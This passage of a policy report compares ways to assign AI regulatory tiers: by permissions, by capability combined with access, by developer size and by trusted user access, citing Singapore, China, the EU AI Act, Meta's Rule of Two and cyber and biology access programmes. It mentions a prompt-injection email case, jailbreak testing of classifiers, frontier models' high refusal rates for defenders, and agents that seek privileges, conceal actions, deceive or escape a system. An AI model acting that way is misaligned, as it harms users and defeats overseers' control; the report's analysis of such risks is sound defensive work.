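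IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access to outside systems, give it a managed identity and require human approval at important points, such as before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. It also advises them to audit their human oversight regularly, because approvers may come to trust the agent too much. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a company has many of them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the factors an organisation should weigh for itself before deployment, including access to sensitive data, whether actions are reversible, and how much error the field can tolerate. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 IMDA added case studies on subjects such as multi-agent systems and agents bought from third parties.

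The American work on agent identity is also voluntary and at an earlier stage. The project that Booth and colleagues outlined in February 2026 would produce a practice guide with worked examples. The guide would show companies how to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the person who delegated the work, log what the agent does, and control its rights through existing standards such as OAuth, a common system for issuing access tokens. The project does not rank permissions by how dangerous they are. It initially covers agents inside organisations, where the operator has most control, and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

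A list of permissions may not be enough, because an agent that gains new tools can combine data from several sources. In the draft, Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of the combined answer and whether the user is allowed to see it. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk by one of the draft's authors. The identity-management company IDMWORKS reports that another part of the same institute launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent identity.

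China's guidelines on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other bodies issued in May 2026, divide an agent's decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say and the right to know what the agent is doing, and agents must not exceed their authorisation, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In Sinocism's translation, an official at the Cyberspace Administration linked agents' "elevated permissions" to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

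China's heavier duties for AI agents seem to depend more on the sector than on the agent's permissions. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk ones. An agent that books hospital appointments could therefore face stricter rules than one that spends a retailer's money.

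The official account from China's State Council calls the Chinese document "implementation guidelines", and *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, calls it "high-level opinions". *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) instead describes a binding regulation in effect since 15 July. That article appears to be machine-written and may have confused the document with separate rules on humanlike AI services that took effect the same day. The official wording is better evidence, so companies' firm duties probably depend on standards and rules that regulators have yet to write.

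Few governments have got even this far. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements under an indicator covering limits on permissions and control over deployment.

### The same permissions in different hands

Suppose two companies each let an agent run their payroll. One agent uses a model that often misreads spreadsheets, and the other uses the best model available. A rule based only on permissions puts both in the same tier.

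There is a good argument for setting an agent's tier by its permissions. If two agents, one more capable than the other, have access to a payroll account that can pay out $1 million a month, that is roughly the most either can lose through the account in a month, and the weaker one may lose it sooner by mistake. A limit on payments protects the company whether the agent is confused, malicious or tricked by an outsider.

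The argument fails if the stronger agent is skilled enough to get out of the payroll system, because a limit on payroll payments doesn't protect the company's other systems. A permission-based tier also misses chatbots that have no tools but give dangerous advice. Tsipursky partly concedes the point about skill. His proposal uses permissions to set the controls, but it also relies on evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges, coordinate with one another or conceal what they do, and to find out "which capabilities become dangerous when paired with real authority".

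### Ordinary software with wide permissions

Companies already run a lot of software with dangerous permissions. A conventional payroll program pays everyone's salary each month, and a backup program can read and copy almost every file a company owns. A rule based only on permissions would put both in the top tier. A cap on autonomous steps would suit them even less, because a nightly backup may copy a million files without human approval.

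The rule could be limited to agents. A payroll program follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, so the company can test what it will do. An agent chooses its own steps and may respond to text that an outsider has planted. This distinction is reasonable, but permissions alone would no longer set the tier. The law would have to distinguish agents from conventional software as well as from chatbots. IMDA's framework notes that software agents following fixed rules have existed for a long time, and Booth and colleagues had to ask the public how AI agents differ from other software agents. Many products will combine agents with conventional software, for example a payroll program with an agent that decides when to run it.

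### Who would classify millions of deployments?

California can look for a handful of large developers, but a regulator that sets tiers by permissions would have to review individual deployments, because permissions differ in each one. One company may run hundreds of agents with different credentials. Reviewing a million deployments, at one working day each, would take about 4,500 reviewers a full year. Many reviews would soon be out of date as employees connected new tools.

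The practical approach is for companies to classify their own agents and auditors to check a sample. Singapore offers a self-assessment guide for its AI governance frameworks, and ARC gives companies a questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule. A law could require companies to keep their answers and apply the matching controls, and could penalize a company if an auditor found that it had put an agent in too low a tier. Most assistants would need little more than a short record, so auditors could concentrate on agents that can move money or change live systems.

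An auditor could check the tier a company chose against its access-management software, which already records who may read or change what. This works only if agents have their own identities, since otherwise the auditor may not know that an agent exists. The American work on agent identity is therefore relevant to a permission-based rule, even though it contains no tiers.

Companies that classify their own agents have an incentive to score them leniently, and Gardhouse and colleagues already criticise the EU's AI Act for relying on industry self-regulation that is poorly suited to agents. Some of ARC's scores leave plenty of room for leniency because they depend on judgment, such as whether an agent's mistakes would affect one department or the whole company. It is easy to establish whether an agent can change a database. A law could tie the top tier to a few permissions that auditors can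 verify, such as moving money or changing a production system.

Companies could respond to a short list of permissions by dividing the work. One agent might draft a change to a production system, a second might approve it, and ordinary software might carry it out. Neither agent would then hold a listed permission. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which doesn't help when every member scores low but the combination is dangerous. The auditor would have to trace what the agents and the software can do together.

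## Setting the tier by capability and access together

The strictest controls, such as isolation and human approval of each action, are expensive. A combination rule reserves them for a small top tier, which a system enters only if it has both high capability and broad access. A less capable payroll agent with wide permissions would stay out of this tier, as would a highly capable model on a computer with no network connection. A highly capable agent with credentials for a company's live servers would be in it.

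The tier depends on both capability and access because a system with little of either can do less harm. A model can't attack servers it can't reach. An agent that can reach them but writes poor code may well break something, but is unlikely to take over the rest of the network.

### Capabilities that a system can use or reach

Much of this thinking goes back to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper separates what a system could ever do from what its surroundings let it do. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do by using those affordances to gain new ones.

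If a model can write working attack code, that skill is part of its absolute capabilities even when it runs on an isolated computer. If its operator lets it run programs on an office network, attacking another machine on that network becomes a contextual capability. If one of those machines holds a saved password for the company's cloud account, the model can reach that account too.

At the last step, the access a system is granted differs from the access it can obtain, which complicates any rule for combining capability and access. A rule that pairs capability with granted access alone will tend to underrate the most skilled systems, because they can gain the most additional access.

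*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* recommends that auditors review any proposal to change a system's affordances. A developer that wanted to let a released model browse the internet would need an audit first, even though the model had not changed. The depth of the audit would depend on both the model's capabilities and its affordances. Under the framework, guardrails, staged release and good security count as ways to limit affordances, so the term covers more than permissions.

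*The Loss of Control Playbook* builds on this work. It treats a system's capabilities as a ceiling and says that affordances partly determine how close the system gets to that ceiling. If a task requires a risky affordance, the operator can narrow it with permissions, for example by limiting internet access to a few approved sites. The playbook also recommends that developers account for future systems that could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. That access would depend on the system's skill at persuasion, even though a person granted it.

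A mathematical argument in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) also supports judging capabilities in combination. The paper starts from a common kind of diagram in which an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. Such a diagram can't represent two capabilities that produce a third only when a system has both. The paper counts tools and calls to other software as capabilities, so its argument covers access as well as skill. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and email people outside the company can leak the records by email, but an agent with only one of those tools can't.

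The argument proves that dangerous combinations can exist, but not that they are common. There are also many combinations to check, since an agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs of tools and 9,880 sets of three. A usable law would have to name a few combinations that matter, or sort capability and access into broad classes and combine those.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) merges the two factors in its Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, which defines capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or changing documents. Systems with more of these capabilities get more scrutiny than low-risk ones. A company then has a single list to check, which is more stable than a list of tools because several tools may allow the same action. But two agents that can both run code look the same on this list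 even if one is a far better hacker, a difference that a combination rule is meant to catch.

### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes tiers based on a different combination of properties, namely autonomy, generality and intelligence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, argues that artificial general intelligence would combine all three, and that risk rises as a system becomes strong in more of them. A system's tier is the number of these properties it has to a high degree, with a separate limit on computing power at the top.

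| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
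| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car or a trading bot does. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope that includes tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It is strongly intelligent if it performs as well as human experts on the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, beats any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it is in RT1. GPT-3 is also in RT1 because it was general but often wrong. OpenAI's o3 is in RT2 because it was both general and expert.

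This scheme accounts for access only through autonomy. A developer that built o3 into an agent able to complete long tasks unsupervised would move it from RT2 to RT3 without retraining it. Such an agent would be in the same tier whether it worked on scientific papers or controlled a bank's payments, although the bank has much more to lose. Counting properties also gives each one the same weight, so a mediocre trading bot and a program that outperforms every human biologist at one task are in the same tier.

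The duties for RT3 would amount to a ban for now, because nobody has produced the kind of formal proof they require for a large general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute expects that AI systems will be able to write software with proofs that it meets its specifications, and it wants developers to deploy that software instead of models that nobody can verify. Meanwhile, the tier would probably cover agents that companies already sell, since some of them write and test software for hours without help. The institute would accept that result because it thinks narrower tools can provide almost all the benefits of AI.

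RT4 limits computing power, regardless of capability or access. Its training limit is ten times the threshold in the American state laws, and its limit for use equals roughly 250,000 H100 chips running at the rate assumed earlier. A system above either limit would be illegal, however weak or well isolated, until an international agreement raised that limit.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a more practical combination rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*, to help companies that build agents limit the damage from prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the company should have some other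 reliable way to check its actions.

An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, can see its owner's private correspondence and can send replies. A stranger could therefore send it a message telling it to forward the owner's bank statements. The company could remove one of these properties by letting the assistant read only messages from known senders, or keep all three and ask the owner to approve each reply.

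Meta adapted the idea from a rule in Google's Chromium browser project. Programmers there avoid writing code that handles untrusted input, uses a programming language prone to memory errors and runs with high privileges, all at once. Engineers can apply both rules by looking at a design, without measuring how likely an attack is to succeed.

The Rule of Two combines different kinds of access and exposure but leaves out the model's capability. That makes sense for prompt injection, since an outsider may be able to trick a strong model as well as a weak one, and a company can't safely assume that its model will resist every attempt. But an agent that takes instructions only from its owner has at most two of the properties, so it passes, even though it could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege.

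### How far European law has gone

The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining capability and access in one legal test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The second is by a Commission decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

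*Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider for the second route. They include the model's size, its training data and compute, its types of input and output, and how many users it has. Point (e) covers tests of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Tools therefore count as part of the evidence about capability, and access has no criterion of its own.

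In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model. This seems right for borderline cases. If a model trained below the threshold performs like the leading models once it can search the web and run code, its tools could justify putting it in the higher class.

However, access alone probably can't change a model's class. The European Commission still has to find capabilities or an impact equal to those of a model in the first group, and a weak model with a thousand tools may have neither. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but it sets no comparable threshold for tools or permissions. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, which also suggests that no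 single one is enough.

The designation applies to the model, not to one customer's use of it. If a bank gives a small model control of its payments, that doesn't put every copy of the model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary, so it could still develop a test aimed more directly at access.

The Code of Practice, which helps developers in that class comply, gives access a larger role. Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* groups possible sources of systemic risk under three headings. The first lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to use tools. The second lists 10 propensities, or model tendencies, such as lawlessness or collusion with other models. The third lists 13 affordances and other factors, including access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight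 and the number of users.

A company that signs the Code considers all three when it looks for risks, but the lists don't assign a tier. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code's risk tiers as linked to model capabilities. A company might therefore add safeguards because new tools make a model more dangerous, but keep the model in the same tier.

The Code's glossary also treats versions of a model "with access to different tools" as versions of one model, so a developer can add a powerful tool without having a new model to assess. Measure 7.6 largely closes this loophole by requiring the developer to update its report to the EU's AI Office if extra tools materially change the model's affordances and undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed version on the market. This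 is close to the audit of new affordances that Sharkey and colleagues wanted, although the developer carries out the assessment itself.

The chapter applies to developers of models, so it doesn't cover a customer that builds a system by connecting the tools. Developers have to consider only the customer uses they can reasonably foresee, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers can't foresee all the risks.

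The Act has a separate "high-risk" class for whole systems, based mainly on their intended use. It covers safety components of regulated products and eight areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the administration of justice. An agent that operates a power grid might well qualify, while an equally skilled agent with full control of a retailer's servers might not. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its relevant materials, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough. This would include many flexible agents because of their possible uses, regardless of the credentials they hold. The main duties for this class don't begin until December 2027.

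### Adding, multiplying or requiring both

A regulator that scores capability and access from 1 to 5 could add the two scores, multiply them or require a minimum of each. The choice determines which systems are in the top tier.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on the other. A model that scores 5 for capability and 1 for access gets 6, the same as a system that scores 3 on both. Addition therefore suits cases where each factor is dangerous by itself. It fits the pairing view badly, because a high enough score on one factor can raise a system's tier even if the other score is very low.

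Multiplying the scores favors balanced systems, so the first system now scores 5 and the second 9. This is closer to the idea that skill magnifies the effect of access, but the result depends on how the regulator numbers the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a system with scores of 5 and 1 has a product of 5, and one with scores of 2 and 2 has a product of 4. If the regulator numbers the same levels from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the order reverses even though the systems haven't changed. Multiplying is safe only if the scores measure real quantities, but a capability score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much skill as a score of 2.

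Setting a minimum for each score avoids this problem. The regulator might require at least 4 for capability and at least 4 for access for the top tier, and the numbers assigned to the levels would not matter as long as their order stayed the same. The drawback is that a system with scores of 5 and 3 escapes the top tier, while one with scores of 4 and 4 is in it. Companies would have a strong reason to keep one score just below the minimum, which is welcome if they do it by removing credentials but not if they do it by testing less thoroughly.

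Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine multiplication and addition in a formula for banks, which already keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by importance. Their July 2026 paper scores each agent as follows:

R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

I is the impact of the worst mistake or manipulation, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy (not access), from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the tool score, capped at 20. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. An agent enters the middle tier at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

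An agent with the highest impact and full autonomy has an I × A of 50. Even with no tools, it scores 0.6 × 50 = 30, which puts it in the top tier. Tools can add at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so they can't raise an otherwise harmless agent even to the middle tier. One of the 17 simulated agents in the paper has 60 tools for reading internal records, but its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1. It scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. If the formula added the raw tool score to I × A, this agent would score 32 and rank near the top.

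The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but the paper's own examples contradict this. A simulated agent that reports on the bank's capital has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, which gives it 24 points and would put it in the middle tier. Its tools add 5 points, and the total of 29 puts it in the top tier. Twenty-five tools that only read internal data would have had the same effect. The cap limits how much tools count, but they can still raise the tier of an agent that is close to the threshold.

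The formula also scores agents too low when people check them only after they act. If a person reviews an agent's logs once a day, its autonomy is 3, and the highest score it can get is 0.6 × 30 + 8 = 26. An agent that can trade all day without approval therefore can't reach the top tier, even though it could lose a large amount of money before the review.

None of the three scores measures how capable the model is. Impact describes what could go wrong, but the paper defines an impact of 10 as direct write access to a trading system or a credit-decision engine, with nobody confirming the actions. Access therefore counts twice, in both the impact and tools scores. This overlap helps when an inventory is incomplete. If somebody forgot to register an agent's trading tool, the agent could be listed with an impact of 10 and no tools, and the formula would still put it in the top tier if it was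 fully autonomous. A rule that required both a high impact and a registered irreversible tool would miss it.

That example illustrates a general drawback of requiring both factors. Suppose tests identify 80% of highly capable systems, audits identify 80% of those with wide access, and the errors are independent. A rule that requires both factors would catch only 64% of the systems that belong in the top tier. A rule that required only one of them would catch 96%, but would also put many harmless systems in the top tier. The choice depends on whether missing a dangerous system is worse than burdening a safe one, and for the most serious harms it usually is.

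### A worked grid

A regulator can avoid formulas by sorting capability and access into a few classes and assigning a tier to each combination. The grid below is an illustration and does not come from any law or proposal. It has light, middle and top tiers, and only systems with both high capability and wide access are in the top tier.

| Capability | Gives answers only | Reads private data or acts in a closed environment | Changes live systems, spends money or orders laboratory work |
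|---|---|---|---|
| Low: unreliable at skilled work | Light | Light (**memo assistant**) | Middle |
| Medium: about as good as a trained professional | Light (**protein-design website**) | Middle | Middle (**coding agent with production credentials**) |
| High: could seriously help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | Middle | Middle | Top (**frontier agent with design tools and a cloud-laboratory account**) |

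The memo assistant runs on a small model and reads its user's files, so it needs little more than basic records. If the company replaced the small model with a frontier model, the assistant would move to the bottom row and the middle tier, even though it did the same job. Making every office follow strict rules for summarising memos would be unreasonable. The burden would be less unreasonable if most of the middle tier's duties in that row fell on the developer, who could train the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor for misuse for all its customers.

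The coding agent can take down the company's service, which justifies limited credentials, logs and human approval for the riskiest changes. If the developer then discovered that the underlying model was skilled enough for major cyberattacks, the agent would move to the top tier even though the company had changed nothing. A rule that combines capability and access therefore needs a way to bring together what the developer knows about the model and what the customer knows about its access. The developer could publish each model's capability level, and customers could find that row in the tier table and choose the column for the access they had granted. The developer would also have to notify customers when a level changed.

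The protein-design website takes a scientist's request and returns a sequence. It can't order anything or operate equipment. A tool for designing industrial enzymes fits the medium row, but one that could seriously help someone make a dangerous virus would belong in the high row and the middle tier. The grid is weakest for tools like these because it measures what the software can access and leaves out the user's laboratory. Anyone in the world may be able to open the website.

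The last system is a frontier agent that runs biological design tools and has an account with a cloud laboratory, a company whose robots run experiments that customers order online. The agent can design something, have it made and use the results to improve the design. There is limited evidence on whether general-purpose models and biological tools are riskier together, but the combination removes steps that would otherwise require a skilled person. As with permission-based tiers, the rule would have to count everything the combined system can access, or the operator could leave the top tier by moving the laboratory account to a separate program.

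A strict version of the grid would put two kinds of system in too low a tier. A chatbot that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would stay in the middle tier because it has no tools, even though the user could carry out the physical steps. A weak model in control of a power grid would also stay there, even though its incompetence makes an accident more likely. A regulator could fix both by adding a row for extreme capability and a column for extremely critical systems, each leading to the top tier regardless of the other factor. This rule would be harder to explain, but it would answer the most serious objections to pairing capability with access.

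### A precedent from biological research

The United States has already tried a rule that applied only to projects that met two conditions. In March 2012, after two laboratories had made a bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets through the air, the US government published a policy on overseeing the most worrying dual-use research. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but somebody could also use its results to cause harm. The policy covered federally funded projects that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could also produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease easier to spread or harder to treat. Projects that met both conditions went to a further review of whether they were truly "of concern". Ordinary work on a listed pathogen did not go to this review, and neither did a worrying experiment on an unlisted one.

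The two lists kept the number of reviews small, and scientists could tell in advance whether the policy covered their work. But the pathogen list was too short. It contained no coronavirus, for example, so research that made a coronavirus more transmissible fell outside the policy. A separate framework from 2017 covered some work on potential pandemic pathogens, which left institutions with two overlapping sets of rules. In 2023 the government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended extending the 2012 approach to any human, animal or plant pathogen if the research could be expected to have one of the listed effects.

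In May 2024, the government published a single policy to replace both sets of rules a year later. The new policy kept the two-part test but covered far more pathogens and more types of experiment. It also created a second, stricter category for research likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of such pathogens.

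If an AI law covers only systems that have both a listed dangerous capability and a listed kind of access, a system can escape when either list is out of date. The law could instead describe the harmful results it is meant to prevent, as the stricter category did for pandemics. That description would go out of date more slowly, but people would have to predict results, which is harder than checking a list.

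American policy moved further in that direction on 5 May 2025, the day before the new rules took effect. President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this research by its effects on any infectious agent or toxin, rather than by a list of pathogens. It also required the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving scientists unsure which projects the final rules would cover.

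## Setting the tier by who develops the system and who uses it

A regulator can also set controls according to who develops a system and who uses it. One approach puts the strictest duties on the largest AI developers, whichever models they are working on. Another restricts a dangerous capability to users who can show who they are and why they need it.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, makes a detailed case for the first approach. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing power instead.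 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Their main objection to model-based rules is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation that such models do during use, which is the problem Osogami raised.

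Compute is also hard to count. Developers train models partly on text generated by other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate it. They would also have to decide whether to count repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. If two states decided differently, the same model could fall under one state's law but not the other's.

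A law could use dangerous capabilities as its trigger instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. In another of their examples, a developer has a highly skilled agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each might pass its tests, but the two could be dangerous together. A rule that covers the whole company would apply to both models.

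They also object to regulating uses. In 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs and services. Read literally, the bill might have required an assessment from a company that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users are also poorly placed to notice that a model learned during training to deceive people.

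Ball and Ramakrishnan take banking as their precedent because they think AI is more like banking than medicine. American regulators supervise many financial firms as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. If AI were regulated like banking, a covered developer might report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

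A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. A spending trigger would also cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything. Such a laboratory avoids the heavier duties in the American state laws because those duties depend on revenue.

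### A small developer with a dangerous tool

RoseTTAFold, the protein-structure program, would have cost about $10,000 to train, far below the $1 billion in the sample law. A university that built a dangerous biological tool at that price would have no duties under that law. Even a company that spent billions on such tools might have none, because the law counts only research on general abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal.

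They take more seriously a related worry that dangerous skills might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit that they have no "very good answer" to it. A second company-based rule might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Governments might then consider restricting who can own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

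This gap is serious, but there is still a case for company-wide duties, because the largest developers are likely to meet many new dangers first and governments need some way to hear about them. However, a dangerous tool may cost less than a car, so a developer's size can't be the only basis for putting a system in the top tier. A rule based on size also leaves out customers, as the model-based laws do.

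### How trusted access works

Trusted access schemes vet the user. Here, "access" means what a person can get from a model, not what the model can reach. Suppose a hospital's security team wants an AI model to check whether a criminal could exploit a flaw in the hospital's software. The team applies to the provider, describes the work and names the account it will use. The provider checks the applicants' identities and stated purpose. In some schemes, the hospital must also vouch for its staff and take some responsibility for what they do.

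If the provider approves the team, it sets conditions, such as testing only systems the hospital owns. It monitors the account for requests that don't fit the stated purpose. If it finds misuse, it can withdraw the approval and enforce that decision, because the model runs on computers the provider controls.

If a tier is based only on the model, the same rules apply to this team and to a criminal who sends the same request, so the provider has to refuse both or help both. Many defenders have met high refusal rates from frontier models for this reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

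### Fable and Mythos: one model with different safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released the model's successor under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

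Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be part of an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Fable tells the user when this happens. In early data, this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

That figure doesn't measure misuse, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. It is also an average over all users. At launch, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, so a biologist may have triggered the safeguard in almost every session, while a novelist may never have triggered it.

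Anthropic can lift each set of safeguards separately. It planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists and leave the cyber ones in place. A researcher designing a gene therapy does not need help with cyberattacks, so the plan follows the principle of least privilege more closely than a single "trusted" status would.

The arrangement depends on the classifiers, because anyone who got past them would have something close to Mythos. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help catch them, it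 keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' data.

Anthropic has kept this approach, apart from an interruption over US export controls. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. On one test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. Fable 5.2, the public version, can therefore be almost as useful for some scientific work, although the average score may hide a larger loss in restricted fields.

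Some customers can now benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users steer the model. A security product can run Mythos in the background and return only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, so the customer cannot ask for an attack. Because a list of flaws can still help an attacker, the provider must make sure that customers scan only code they own. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar step in August, when the company offered its cyber models to security companies for use in their products.

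### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders is called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, customers can have one of three levels of access:

| Level | What the user gets | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General-purpose models with ordinary safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from some of the same models, for defensive work | Individuals and organisations |
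| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from more of those models, plus specialised cyber models | Organisations only |

Blue changes only the model's safeguards. Red also gives users access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an additional approval.

According to the guide, the vetting also depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol refuses Blue users less often, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical for cyber risk, keeps its ordinary safeguards for them. Only Red users can have those safeguards reduced. OpenAI thus requires more trust in the user as the model becomes more capable. This resembles a combination rule, but it combines capability with trust in the user instead of the system's permissions.

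Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. The reduced safeguards are off by default, so an organisation can turn them on only for particular employees or projects.

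OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Glasswing had about 50 members before June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and Anthropic then extended it to about 150 more. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's announcements report how many applicants the companies rejected, how many approvals they withdrew or how often approved users misused a model. The number of approvals alone can't show whether the vetting is strict, because OpenAI might have approved 2,000 organisations out of 2,100 applicants or out of 20,000.

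### The NTI framework for biological tools

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a similar system for biology. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The framework gives each tool one of four risk levels, mainly according to how useful it would be for causing harm. The checks on users depend on that level and on whether the user downloads the whole model or sends requests to a copy on the provider's servers:

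| Tool's risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
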